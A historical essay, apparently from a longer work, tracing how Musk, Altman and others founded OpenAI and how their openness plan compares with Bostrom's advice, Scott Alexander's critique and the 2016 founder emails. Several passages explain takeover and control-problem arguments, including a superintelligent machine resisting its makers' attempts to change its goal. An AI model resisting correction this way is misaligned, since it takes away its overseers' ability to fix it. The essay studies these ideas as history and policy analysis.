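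His surprise at the lunch is harder to reconcile with what he told Steve Jurvetson in October 2015, that in college he had already identified AI as a technology that would change humanity. He may have expected AI to matter without thinking of it as a danger, or one of the two memories may have changed over time.

Hassabis had his own connections to people who worried about AI. DeepMind's three founders all knew of Yudkowsky's work or had some tie to him, and Metz and colleagues reported that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis spent a year preparing to talk to Thiel about chess before going to a party at his San Francisco house in 2010. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million in DeepMind. Hassabis met Musk about two years later at a conference run by Thiel's investment fund. So a warning about superintelligent machines could have reached Musk through Yudkowsky's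 acquaintances, with nobody from Oxford involved. But Hassabis was a neuroscientist trying to build a machine that could do anything a brain can do, and the worry might have occurred to him without Yudkowsky.

In both accounts, the warning is only that clever machines might destroy people, with no explanation of why they would. Musk could explain about as much in June 2014, when he fell back on *Terminator*, and more in October, when he talked about self-improvement and harmful goals. By the Hassabis story, then, the book did not start Musk's fear, but it may or may not have taught him how the danger would arise.

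### The quarrel with Larry Page

Isaacson writes that a few weeks after the lunch, Musk described DeepMind to Page, at whose Palo Alto house he often stayed. Musk kept returning to the dangers of AI in their late-night conversations, and Page was dismissive. They argued passionately about it at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. Musk said that without safeguards AI might make people irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence, or even in consciousness, since that would be the next stage of evolution. He accused Musk of being speciesist, a term from the animal rights debate for someone biased towards their own species. Musk agreed that he was pro-human.

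Page argued that a machine's consciousness might be just as valuable as a person's, so replacing people would not necessarily be a loss. Sceptics more often argued instead that the danger was remote or that engineers would solve it.

*Superintelligence* offers a reply that works even on Page's terms. If the orthogonality thesis is right, humanity's successor might care only about paperclips and leave nothing for other minds, human or digital. That would not be a next stage of evolution worth celebrating. Musk doesn't make this reply in any of the accounts. He says that he likes humanity, or that the machines will destroy it. The accounts are memories of a conversation at a party and may leave out the better arguments, but the arguments people remember don't sound like Bostrom's.

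Metz and colleagues described the same insult but dated it two years later, to a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday at a Napa Valley resort in July 2015. After dinner on the first night, Musk and Page sat by a fire pit. Page, who has a vocal cord ailment, whispered that people would merge with machines, many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources, and the best would win. Musk said that in that case "we're doomed". Some of the thirty or more guests gathered to listen.

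If the quarrel took place in 2013, Musk was arguing that AI could cause human extinction a year before Bostrom's book appeared, and he then waited two years before founding a laboratory. If it took place in July 2015, he had already read and recommended the book, so the quarrel is not evidence of where he got the idea. But the later date would fit his current account, in which the quarrel pushed him to act.

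The evidence for 2015 is better than the evidence for 2013. The Times reporters interviewed two people who had been at that party, and Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk himself placed the conversation in 2015 when he testified. The 2013 date seems to come from Isaacson's book, which was also the source for Fortune (2023). A book extract on Big Think also gives the summer of 2015, but the writer qualified part of the story with "reportedly", which suggests that the extract relies on someone else's reporting too. The number of articles giving each date is a poor guide, because most of them depend on the same two or three.

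There may have been two quarrels. Isaacson used the quarrel at the party to explain Musk's response when he learned at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind. Musk and his friend Luke Nosek tried to raise the money to stop the sale, and at another party, in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet talking to Hassabis on Skype. Musk told him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". Musk is unlikely to have done this if he agreed with Page, so the two had probably fallen out over AI by then, even if Page had not yet called him a speciesist.

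The best evidence on this point is a biography that Ashlee Vance published in May 2015. In a passage reprinted in Science Friday's *A Peek Inside the Mind of Elon Musk*, Musk tells Vance over dinner that he fears Page might be building a fleet of robots with artificial intelligence that could destroy mankind. "I'm really worried about this," he said. Vance wrote this down before the July party, when no lawsuit was in view. It confirms that Musk feared Page in particular, and that he did so before the date when, in his sworn account, Page's attitude alarmed him. The fleet of robots is closer to the film *Terminator* than to anything in Bostrom.

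### Musk on the witness stand

On 28 April 2026, the first day of his testimony against OpenAI, Musk told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist.'" According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as the AI survived. Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and answered, "An open-source non-profit."

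Musk had a great deal to gain from that last step. If the founders had conceived OpenAI as the opposite of Google, its non-profit form was part of its purpose and they could hardly drop it later. He argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity, and he was asking for more than $150 billion in damages. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, added that Musk wanted Altman off OpenAI's board and that a victory could derail the company's plans to sell shares to the public. OpenAI answered that it had never promised to stay a non-profit forever, and that Musk was trying to help xAI, the competitor he launched in 2023.

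Isaacson and the Times had both published accounts of the quarrel in 2023, before Musk sued, so he didn't invent it for the trial. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* called it an "oft-told story". But his dispute with OpenAI was already under way in 2023. That February he summoned Altman to Twitter's offices, told him to bring the founding documents, and challenged him to justify turning a charity into a business. By spring he was starting his own AI company.

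Several documents fit the sworn version badly.

Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk on 25 May 2015, weeks before the July party. In that message, the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he already argued that someone other than Google should build AI first. He sent a fuller plan on 24 June, and Musk agreed to all of it. If Page delivered the insult in July, it cannot be the reason for a project that Altman and Musk had already approved, though it may well be why Musk put so much money and effort into it.

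The link between wanting an opposite to Google and choosing a non-profit is even weaker. In November 2015 Musk told Altman that an ordinary company with a charity beside it was probably better. When OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him in court about his emails on this, Musk replied that the questions were "designed to trick me". Each side starts its account at a point that suits its case. The timeline OpenAI had published by then begins in November 2015, with Musk questioning the non-profit, and so leaves out the May and June emails in which he and Altman had discussed safety and the good of the world.

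Musk also testified that he had come up with the idea for OpenAI, thought of the name, recruited the key people and taught them everything he knew. But Altman put the idea in writing in his May email, and Musk's lukewarm reply is odd if the idea was his own. Musk could still have had the same thought earlier and talked about it. Isaacson wrote that Musk had been hosting dinners to discuss how to counter Google and make AI safer, but he gave no dates or guests.

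Musk's court testimony suggests that he and Page fell out over the hiring of Ilya Sutskever rather than their disagreement about the value of the human species. He said Page refused ever to speak to him again after he hired Sutskever away from Google. Fortune had also dated the real end of the friendship to the hiring. The Times reporters wrote that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's testimony because Sutskever had not yet left Google.

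### The President and the ethics board

Isaacson supplied two more steps between the quarrel and OpenAI, and the dates of both cause trouble.

When Google bought DeepMind, Page agreed to set up a safety council with Musk as a member. It met once, at SpaceX, and those present included Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Musk decided the council was worthless. Isaacson writes that he therefore began to hold his dinners and went to see President Obama, who met him privately in May 2015. Musk explained the risk and suggested regulation. "Obama got it", he told Isaacson, but he came away sure that the President wouldn't do anything, and then turned to Altman.

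Metz and colleagues dated the ethics board's first meeting to 14 August 2015, citing three people who knew about it. They reported that DeepMind's founders had insisted on the board, along with a ban on military use, as a condition of selling to Google. If that date is right, the meeting came three months after Musk saw Obama and nearly two after he approved Altman's plan, so disappointment with the board caused neither. By then, Musk had already arranged to compete with the company whose ethics board he was hosting. He may have gone in with an open mind and made his decision because of the meeting, or he may have made up his mind about Google long before and later found the useless meeting a good way to explain it.

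Musk told the court that he had met Obama only to warn him about AI. Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever said that the meeting was about AI safety. Isaacson had reported this, but he quoted only Musk, so his account doesn't independently confirm the claim. It is still plausible, because Musk had already publicly called for government oversight, and by June he and Altman were planning their letter on regulation.

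In most accounts, the group decided to found OpenAI at a dinner, which Isaacson placed in Palo Alto and the Times reporters at the Rosewood hotel, a few weeks after the July party. The guests discussed whether the world would be safer with a few AI systems under big corporations or many independent ones, and chose many because the systems would check one another. But the plan Altman emailed in June had already favoured spreading AI widely, so although the dinner may have persuaded the researchers who were there, the two founders had the idea earlier. Isaacson also reported Musk's belief that AI should extend the wills of individuals, and Musk's draft of OpenAI's announcement supports that report.

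Musk told the jury he wanted to avoid a *Terminator* outcome and get a *Star Trek* one. The nine jurors had probably not read *Superintelligence*, and the judge had narrowed what an expert witness could say about extinction, so he had little room to explain instrumental goals. Still, his public explanation in 2026 was closer to the one he gave in June 2014 than to anything he said after reading the book.

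### Altman and Yudkowsky

In January 2025 Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had been so far outside the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him, because he was "saying I wanted to start an AGI effort". Fortune (2025) repeated this, along with his claim that he had "stalked" Sutskever to get him to join. Musk says that he recruited Sutskever himself, though both men probably tried to.

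Altman remembered more doubt in a conversation with Garry Tan, who now has Altman's old job at Y Combinator. Barchart quoted him saying that they had come very close to not starting OpenAI. He said AGI sounded like a pipe dream, DeepMind seemed impossibly far ahead, and talks about the project through 2015 were "kind of coin flippy".

Altman's May 2015 email to Musk fits the doubtful version better, because in it he put his idea as a question. No known evidence from 2014 supports the bolder version. Both versions flatter Altman as a founder who went ahead when sensible people wouldn't, and he gave them when investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion or more.

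If the bolder recollection is accurate, Altman already wanted to build AGI in 2014, the year *Superintelligence* came out. In that case the book's warnings did not give him the ambition, though they could have supplied the reason he later gave for doing the work carefully. His blog posts of February and March 2015 asked governments to regulate such machines and did not mention any hope of building one. Readers who knew of that ambition would have taken his proposals for slowing down "the bad guys" differently.

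In February 2023, a little over two months after ChatGPT came out, Altman credited Yudkowsky rather than Bostrom, writing on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in the subject, had helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone would fund such work, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

The post was partly a tease. Yudkowsky thinks that a superintelligent machine would very probably kill everyone, so he would not be pleased to hear that he had helped bring one nearer. Altman lost nothing by posting it, and it made a well-known critic look like a supporter. But Altman had no obvious need to mention OpenAI's founding, and what he wrote about DeepMind matches what the Times reported later that year about the introduction to Thiel.

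How Yudkowsky influenced the decision is less clear, because Altman didn't explain. He may have meant that Yudkowsky's writing persuaded the founders that AGI was possible and enormously important, which excited them more than it frightened them, or that it persuaded them AGI was dangerous. The influence may also have been indirect, since Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get started and the founders set up OpenAI largely so that DeepMind would not be alone. Altman's 2015 posts, in which he cited Yudkowsky's AI-in-a-box experiments and thanked MIRI's director, support some influence of each kind.

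In 2015, though, Altman had given the credit to Bostrom's book. The two statements don't contradict each other, because the 2015 one is about what to read on the danger and the later one is about who got people working on AGI. The 2015 statement is better evidence about the book, because Altman wrote it within months of reading the book, when he was trying to explain an argument rather than needle an opponent.

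Altman's testimony in May 2026 adds nothing about what he was reading in 2014, which neither lawyer had a reason to ask about. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), the testimony dealt with the 2017 quarrel over who would control a for-profit company. Altman said that when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk replied that perhaps he should pass it to his children. Altman called Musk's later conduct jealousy. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, focused on Altman's honesty and opened by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, to which Altman replied, "I believe so."

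### Did Altman copy Musk?

In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao described the private dinner of summer 2015. Musk had formed a good impression of Altman, who was fourteen years younger, and above all thought they agreed on the need to develop and govern AI with care. Hao also reported Musk's claim, made in his lawsuit years later, that it was as if Altman had mirrored everything Musk had ever said about AI to win his trust (Hao 2025, *Book excerpt*). People sometimes quote this claim as Hao's own finding.

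She was more cautious herself, telling Scientific American in "OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI" that it was really hard to tell whether Altman believed AGI could save or kill everybody, or had found it politically useful to appeal to people who did.

Musk had an obvious interest in saying that Altman had mirrored his views, because his case was stronger if he had been deceived than if he had changed his mind. Some of the dates do fit his account, and Altman could have written his posts to please Musk. The first opened with nearly the same claim that Musk had made at MIT four months earlier, and the second asked for regulation, as Musk had.

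But Altman published those posts three months before he proposed a laboratory, and they contain a good deal that Musk hadn't said in public, such as the guess about the Fermi paradox. He also showed drafts to some of the best-informed critics of his argument. That would be a lot of effort to flatter one investor. A simpler explanation for the resemblance is that both men had read and recommended *Superintelligence*, which would make them sound alike even if neither copied the other.

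If Altman did tailor anything for Musk, it was more likely the point about Google in his first email, since his February post had been about indifferent machines, whoever built them. He didn't explain the point, and Musk wouldn't have needed him to. Altman could have read about Musk losing sleep over Page in Vance's biography, which came out the same month as the email, but he could just as easily have heard about it from Musk.

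Hagey's *The Optimist*, the other 2025 biography, takes a similar view of who used whom, at least on one reviewer's reading. Her publisher quotes Tim Wu's judgement in The New York Times Book Review that the book shows Altman outfoxing Musk and "leveraging Musk's paranoia" to raise enormous sums. This is notable because Altman gave interviews for the book and had every chance to correct that impression. Hagey brings in Yudkowsky at the very beginning, according to the Washington Free Beacon's review, *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*, which calls him the founder of the field of AGI. Hardly any AI researcher would agree with that, but this opening is further evidence that people writing about Altman now begin the story of these ideas in Berkeley rather than Oxford.

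Hao told Big Think that, just before her book came out, Altman recommended that people read the two books about him that he had taken part in. Hers was the only other one. Hagey had better access than Hao because Altman cooperated with her, but Hao was freer to doubt what he told people.

### Bostrom in the histories

Neither Isaacson's extract nor the syndicated version of the Times investigation mentions Bostrom or his book. The book may have mattered less than the founders' praise of it in 2014 and 2015 suggests. But the omission could also be because journalists who write about billionaires want scenes, and a quarrel beside a swimming pool makes a better scene than a man reading. Their sources could remember a party, whereas nobody else was there when Musk read *Superintelligence*.

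In November 2015 Khatchadourian reported that Bostrom's supporters compared *Superintelligence* to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's attack on pesticides, which helped to start the modern environmental movement. Ten years later Tom Ough, whose book includes *the misfit prodigy*, was more restrained. He called *Superintelligence* a wild success, thanks partly to Bostrom's gift for fables, and listed the praise from Musk, Gates and Altman, and Musk's money. In that passage he didn't claim that the book had led anyone to found a company. He also noted that FHI's critics later used Musk's enthusiasm against it. Oxford's press office had advertised the connection with Musk in 2015, but by 2025 Bostrom and his former colleagues had less to gain from it.

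Bostrom has apparently not published a detailed account of his own meetings with Musk or Altman. Ough did ask him about James Martin, the IT entrepreneur and futurist whose money started FHI. People at the institute used to say that Martin had sat next to Bostrom at an Oxford dinner and been "blown away". Bostrom told Ough that he could no longer remember which dinner was which, and that there had been no single turning point.

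## OpenAI's founding plan compared with Bostrom's advice

When Musk and Altman launched OpenAI on 11 December 2015, they kept Bostrom's view that AI might do enormous damage and his principle that everyone should benefit from it. They left out his advice to solve the control problem before building a machine smarter than people. Bostrom also hoped one careful project would lead, whereas they wanted to put AI into as many hands as possible. Both men had recommended *Superintelligence* within the previous seventeen months, so they presumably knew his advice, though it comes late in the book and they may not have finished it.

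### The announcement and Levy's interview

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever signed the launch announcement, which described OpenAI as a non-profit working for humanity as a whole (OpenAI, 2015). They wrote that AI might eventually match people on virtually every intellectual task, and that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". That phrase covers both AI that is built incorrectly, which is Bostrom's control problem, and misuse by people. They discussed AI only up to human level, however, and mentioned neither superintelligence nor safety research. OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world.

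Musk and Altman explained the plan to the journalist Steven Levy, who had questioned Gates about AI in January. The blogger Scott Alexander reprinted much of the interview in *Should AI Be Open?*, his critique of the plan on Slate Star Codex. Musk told Levy that there were two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a few, and that "probably many is good". Altman wanted to put AI in everyone's hands instead of creating one entity vastly stronger than any person. He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, but said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone and not just Google.

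| Bostrom's advice | The founders in December 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treat extinction as a plausible outcome | Damage to society "hard to imagine" | Kept, in milder words |
| Start early, because nobody knows the date | Build a leading laboratory now, because nobody knows the date | Kept, but Bostrom mainly meant safety research |
| Develop superintelligence for the benefit of all | A non-profit working for humanity as a whole | Kept |
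| Solve the control problem first | No mention | Dropped |
| Speed up safety work relative to other AI work | Publish all kinds of work | Dropped |
| Avoid races by collaborating | "Freely collaborate", but compete with Google | Mostly dropped |
| Give one careful project a safe lead | Many AIs of similar strength, in many hands | Reversed |

The three points the founders kept are weak evidence of Bostrom's influence, since any charity promises to benefit the public and Musk had been warning about AI before the book came out. What they dropped is also hard to interpret, because they wrote the announcement to attract researchers. The reversal is more informative, because Altman had already called a "distributed" future the safest when he emailed his plan privately in June 2015 to Musk, whom he didn't need to recruit as a researcher.

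Altman was also less committed to openness in private than he sounded in the interview. In the same June email, which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces, he wrote that he expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Three weeks before the launch, he had proposed that the board must approve releasing any technology that could endanger humanity. If he still meant that, he shouldn't have told Levy that everything would be available to everyone.

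The word "safely" disappeared from OpenAI's announcement within days. In the copy that Conn (2015) reposted for FLI on the day of the launch, in *OpenAI Announced*, OpenAI wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quoted the same wording from OpenAI's website on 12 December. But on 13 December SiliconANGLE (2015) quoted the sentence without "safely", and the word is missing from OpenAI's site today. It is also missing from the drafts that Musk and Altman exchanged on 8 December, so somebody probably added it just before the launch and removed it just after, perhaps only because the grammar was clumsy. Still, "safely" was the announcement's only limit on how widely OpenAI would spread AI, and Alexander was working from a version without it.

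### Why the founders preferred many AIs

Levy asked whether OpenAI would be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil and used its work. Musk said that the founders had debated this "quite a bit". Altman compared the situation to ordinary life, where most people are good and together they contain the few who aren't. If many people have AIs, he said, the AIs of the majority can stop those of the occasional bad actor. But if one AI is vastly stronger than everything else, nothing can counteract it if it goes "off the rails" or Dr. Evil gets hold of it.

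This argument is about control as well as misuse, since an AI that goes off the rails is out of its owner's control. Altman's remedy was to surround it with other AIs. For this to work, the AIs must be roughly equal in strength, most of them must be on our side, and defending against an attack can't be much harder than attacking. Altman gave no reason in the interview to expect any of these conditions to hold.

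Musk gave a fuller version nine months later in an interview with Altman for Y Combinator, *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (Altman, 2016). He called spreading the technology only "the best of the available alternatives" he could think of. He worried less that AI would start to act by itself than that somebody would misuse it, and he pointed out that a dictator or a foreign intelligence agency might steal it even from a well-meaning owner. Theft is a difficulty for Bostrom's careful project, which has to prevent it as well as build a safe machine. But giving the technology away makes sense as protection against theft only if it also leaves the thief with no advantage.

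In the same interview Musk proposed an answer to what he called, using Bostrom's term, "the control problem". He said that people exchange information with computers very slowly, and that a fast connection to the brain would let them merge with AI. If anyone who wanted to could merge, he said, nobody would have to fear an evil AI dictator, "because we are the AI, collectively". Altman had raised the idea of merging in his blog post of March 2015. Merging would add another race to the ones Bostrom worried about, because engineers would have to perfect the connection before others built a machine that didn't need people.

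Not everyone saw a conflict between the plan and the book. Elektor Magazine's *OpenAI* explained Bostrom's control problem and his two groups of solutions, limiting a machine or giving it human values, alongside Altman's case for sharing. The article's title was about "taming" superintelligence by sharing it, though sharing is in neither group.

### Scott Alexander's reply

Alexander published his critique on 17 December, six days after the launch. He opened with a parable about people in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. To prevent tyranny, they invent a bomb that anyone can make from the parts of a Model T car and post the instructions to every household. A badly made bomb can blow up half the world, and within a week somebody makes one badly.

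Alexander thought that Levy and the founders were worrying about the wrong villain. If Dr. Evil got a superintelligent machine to serve his purposes, Alexander would "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because someone would have solved the control problem. He instead imagined a race between Dr. Good, who knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good and give him an unfair advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his discoveries while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on a machine without testing it.

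This is close to Bostrom's model of a race, in which the team that takes fewer precautions finishes first. Alexander added that openness lets the most careless person in the world set the pace, because he can use everyone else's discoveries.

Alexander also tried to explain why AI might pass through the human level quickly. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows to hominids with spears, he wrote, and only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He suspected that human intelligence depends less on brilliant design than on crude limits such as the size of the birth canal. Computers have no such limits, he argued, so once researchers had a machine as clever as a cow, they might reach human level mostly by making it bigger. His conclusion depends on intelligence scores that he openly made up, with cows at 90, chimpanzees at 99 and modern humans at 100. The time evolution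 took is also a doubtful guide to how long engineers need.

His argument about control is stronger, because it doesn't depend on speed alone. Google's mapping program has directed people off cliffs despite years of improvements, but Google can repair it because it doesn't resist. A machine smarter than its makers, and built to pursue a goal, would have a reason to stop them from changing that goal, as Bostrom argues in his instrumental convergence thesis. Its makers would therefore have to find the flaws while the machine was still weak, which takes careful work that Dr. Amoral won't do.

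Alexander also doubted that concentrated power was dangerous enough to justify the risk. Microsoft once looked set to dominate computing, but Apple and Google overtook it. Governments break up companies that grow too strong. An AI's owner could defeat the American government only if the AI grew strong faster than officials could react, and at that speed sharing AI wouldn't produce a balance of power anyway. He wrote that Google taking over the world would not be nearly as bad as human extinction. That is true if Google ruled well, but a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might be an existential risk too.

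Alexander's argument has two other weak points. He wrote as if Dr. Good would have kept his secrets without OpenAI, but the large companies already published much of their research, so OpenAI could make matters only somewhat worse. Dr. Amoral needs a great many computers as well as the plans, and in 2015 the organisations with that many computers were mostly the companies OpenAI was trying to counter.

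Alexander was puzzled because, as he understood it, some of the backers had read Bostrom and were deeply concerned about AI. After talking to people in the field, he suspected that competition had become so intense that the backers no longer believed a careful project could win, and that OpenAI was "an act of desperation". This fits Altman's email of May 2015, in which he doubted that anyone could stop AI. If Alexander was right, the founders had accepted Bostrom's account of the danger but given up on his remedy, so Bostrom had influenced them even though they reversed his advice. Alexander also hoped that OpenAI had some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Altman had proposed one in November, but the public didn't know about it.

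### The plan in a slow and a hard takeoff

The two sides were partly arguing about different futures. Alexander granted that if AI rose slowly from below human level to above it, there would be many AIs of about equal strength, and OpenAI's plan would make the most sense. How hard AI is to control also matters.

| Takeoff | Controlling AI is | Likely effect of sharing AI widely |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Easy | Owners keep one another in check, as the founders hoped |
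| Slow | Hard | More people find the flaws, but more people also run flawed systems |
| Hard | Easy | Whoever starts first wins, and it could be Dr. Evil |
| Hard | Hard | The least careful developer starts first and loses control |

Some arithmetic shows why speed matters so much to the founders' case. Suppose two laboratories have identical code and one starts four weeks after the other. If a system's capability doubles every year, the leader is ahead by

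2^(4/52) ≈ 1.05

or about 5%, and the laggard can still act as a check on it. If capability doubles every week, the leader is ahead by

2^4 = 16

times, and stays sixteen times stronger for as long as both keep growing at that rate. Sharing the code gives everyone the same starting point, but in a hard takeoff a small delay is enough to destroy the balance.

A slow takeoff suits the founders' plan but also makes it less necessary. Companies, courts and governments have years to respond to a monopoly, and engineers have years to notice that a system behaves strangely. In a hard takeoff, the danger of one owner ruling everybody is much greater, but sharing AI doesn't prevent it. The plan is most valuable between these cases, when AI develops too fast for governments to keep up but slowly enough that rival laboratories can.

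Altman had written in February 2015 that progress might look slow and then "go vertical", and in March that what happened with the first superhuman system would be very important. The plan he described to Levy in December works only if neither turns out to be true. He may have changed his mind about the odds, or he may have thought that a hard takeoff would be a disaster whatever anyone did, and so planned for the cases he could affect. It isn't clear from the interview or the announcement which was the case.

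### The emails of January 2016

On 2 January 2016 Demis Hassabis of DeepMind emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket and to criticise OpenAI. He had seen Musk and Altman praising open-source AI in interviews and warned that it was no "panacea" that would "magically solve the safety problem". He thought their approach was "actually very dangerous" and linked to Alexander's essay for some of the more obvious reasons. OpenAI (2024) concealed his name when it published the exchange, but it appears in the version from the court case, which Internal Tech Emails (2026) printed.

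The head of the laboratory that OpenAI was meant to counter put this argument to its founders. According to Musk's biographer, he had also warned Musk about AI in 2012. He had competitive reasons to dislike OpenAI, because its promise to publish helped it hire researchers he wanted. But a competitor who cared only about winning would have welcomed free access to OpenAI's discoveries.

Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever within minutes. Sutskever replied in less than an hour and fairly summarized Alexander's argument that, if there is a hard takeoff and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build the unsafe one. He didn't dispute the argument, and wrote that as AI got closer "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant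 that everyone should benefit from the fruits of AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was right in the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed five minutes later, replying "Yup".

In March 2024 OpenAI used this exchange to argue that Musk had always known that the mission didn't require open-sourcing AGI. The quotation in the text of its post stops before the remark about recruitment. A one-word reply to an email that made several claims is weak evidence of exactly what Musk agreed to. Better evidence comes from March 2016, when Brockman showed him some answers for a Wired fact-checker. Brockman had written that giving research away was best in the short term, and that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He also repeated the argument that many agents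 of similar ability could keep a bad one in check, and added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. Musk replied that this sounded good.

In the released emails from OpenAI's first months, the founders came closest to discussing an argument from *Superintelligence* in the January exchange. Neither Hassabis nor Sutskever named Bostrom, though Alexander had called his own position "Bostromian" and had referred readers to the book. The emails don't show that Alexander changed anyone's plans, since Altman had already expected to keep some work private. But three weeks after the launch, Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, accepted in an email his colleagues saw that openness would become dangerous in a hard takeoff. OpenAI didn't add this to its announcement.

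### Bostrom's own analysis of openness

Bostrom (2016) took up the question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, an FHI technical report that the journal Global Policy published in 2017. He used "openness" to mean putting source code into the public domain and publishing algorithms and ideas as promptly as was practical. He thanked all three of DeepMind's founders and Luke Muehlhauser, formerly of MIRI, for their comments, but did not thank any of OpenAI's founders.

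Bostrom's conclusions depend on how far ahead one looks. In the short term, he thought, nearly any increase in openness is good. Code costs almost nothing to copy, so sharing it spreads useful techniques, though the effect is small because researchers had already published so much. The medium term is less clear. Companies that can't keep their discoveries to themselves may spend less on research, but a single laboratory that chooses to be more open would probably speed up progress. Bostrom expected the results to be good on balance, for example if self-driving vehicles reduced the roughly 1.2 million deaths a year on the roads. Ambitious researchers also like to publish because it builds their reputations, he wrote, so a laboratory can attract them by being open. Sutskever had given the same reason for openness in his email.

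In discussing the long term, Bostrom separated the control problem from what he called the political problem, which is how to get the people who hold such powerful AI to use it for the common good. He quoted Musk's remark to Levy that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", and agreed that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits. But openness can also make this more likely. If computing power is plentiful and the last missing piece is one clever idea, publishing everything else gives a very small team a chance to add that piece and win.

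Openness does most harm, in his view, to the control problem, because it makes the race closer. Suppose a laboratory has a finished system and needs six more months to design and test its controls. With a lead of a year it can afford to stop, but with a lead of a month it can't without handing the lead to someone less careful. The same is true if the safe version is slower. A laboratory that is far ahead can run a system at a hundredth of the speed for a while, and one in a close race can't. As the number of competitors grows, it also becomes more likely that one of them will go ahead without controls. If each has a 5% chance of being that reckless, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is reckless is

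1 − 0.95^n

which is about 14% for three competitors and 92% for fifty. The 5% is only an illustration, but any figure above zero leads to the same place if n is large enough.

Bostrom then responded to the idea that many AIs would keep one another in check. Having many competing humans did little for other hominid species, so having many competing AIs might do little for humans. If laboratories all build on the same published code, their systems may share the same flaw and fail together. Interacting programs can also produce failures that nobody designed, as simple trading programs did in the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010. If a variety of AIs did help, a single developer could build several and carefully balance them, although it would have less reason than rivals to give them different goals.

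Bostrom could imagine the founders' idea working. AIs with different goals would compete for human customers, as companies do, and none would be strong enough to seize control. But companies behave partly because the state makes them, and Bostrom asked who would enforce the law on machines more powerful than any state. Without an answer, people might end up like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, hoping to survive by siding with the right great power. He also worried about technologies that make attack cheaper than defence. If a destructive microbe is cheap for anyone to engineer and protection is very expensive, then more people with advanced AI means more people who might release one. Altman's comparison with ordinary life, where good people contain the bad, doesn't hold in that case.

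Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. Outsiders can spot dangers that a laboratory has talked itself into ignoring, and it is easier to fool oneself about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. A firm promise to share the benefits of AI could also make a race less intense, because a competitor that will benefit even if it loses has less reason to cut corners. Such a promise is much closer to Sutskever's reading of "Open" than to Altman's in the Levy interview. Bostrom objected to sharing the means of building a dangerous machine late in a race, but not to sharing what the machine produces.

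Bostrom also considered Sutskever's policy of starting open and closing later, without mentioning the email, which was still private. He thought it might work, because anything a laboratory published in 2016 would probably have spread by the time it mattered. But if a laboratory can stop being open when it likes, its openness doesn't guarantee that it will share what it develops later, and preventing a monopoly was a main reason for being open. Anyone who joined or admired OpenAI in December 2015 because they thought openness would keep a few people from controlling AI was relying on a policy that its research director expected to be temporary.

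What a laboratory shares matters as much as when it shares it. Bostrom thought openness about safety methods was almost always good, and openness about goals and governance generally good. His doubts were mostly about sharing science and code, and he expected openness about a laboratory's capabilities to have mixed effects. In 2015 OpenAI announced its goals and promised to share code, but it didn't disclose its plan for board approval of dangerous releases, the kind of governance information he generally favored publishing.

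In *Clopen AI*, FLI co-founder Krakovna (2016) sought a compromise between openness and secrecy. She argued that releasing all the code of an AGI would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computers could run it and nobody could be sure of shutting it down. She suggested that a laboratory might publish the code that defines the system's objective and withhold the code that pursues it, so that the public could check the objective without being able to build the system. This helps only if the finished system actually pursues the published objective, and ensuring that it does is a large part of the control problem.

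### The Charter's promise to stop competing

In April 2018, two months after Musk left the board, OpenAI published its Charter, in which it worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI also expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons, while sharing more of its safety research.

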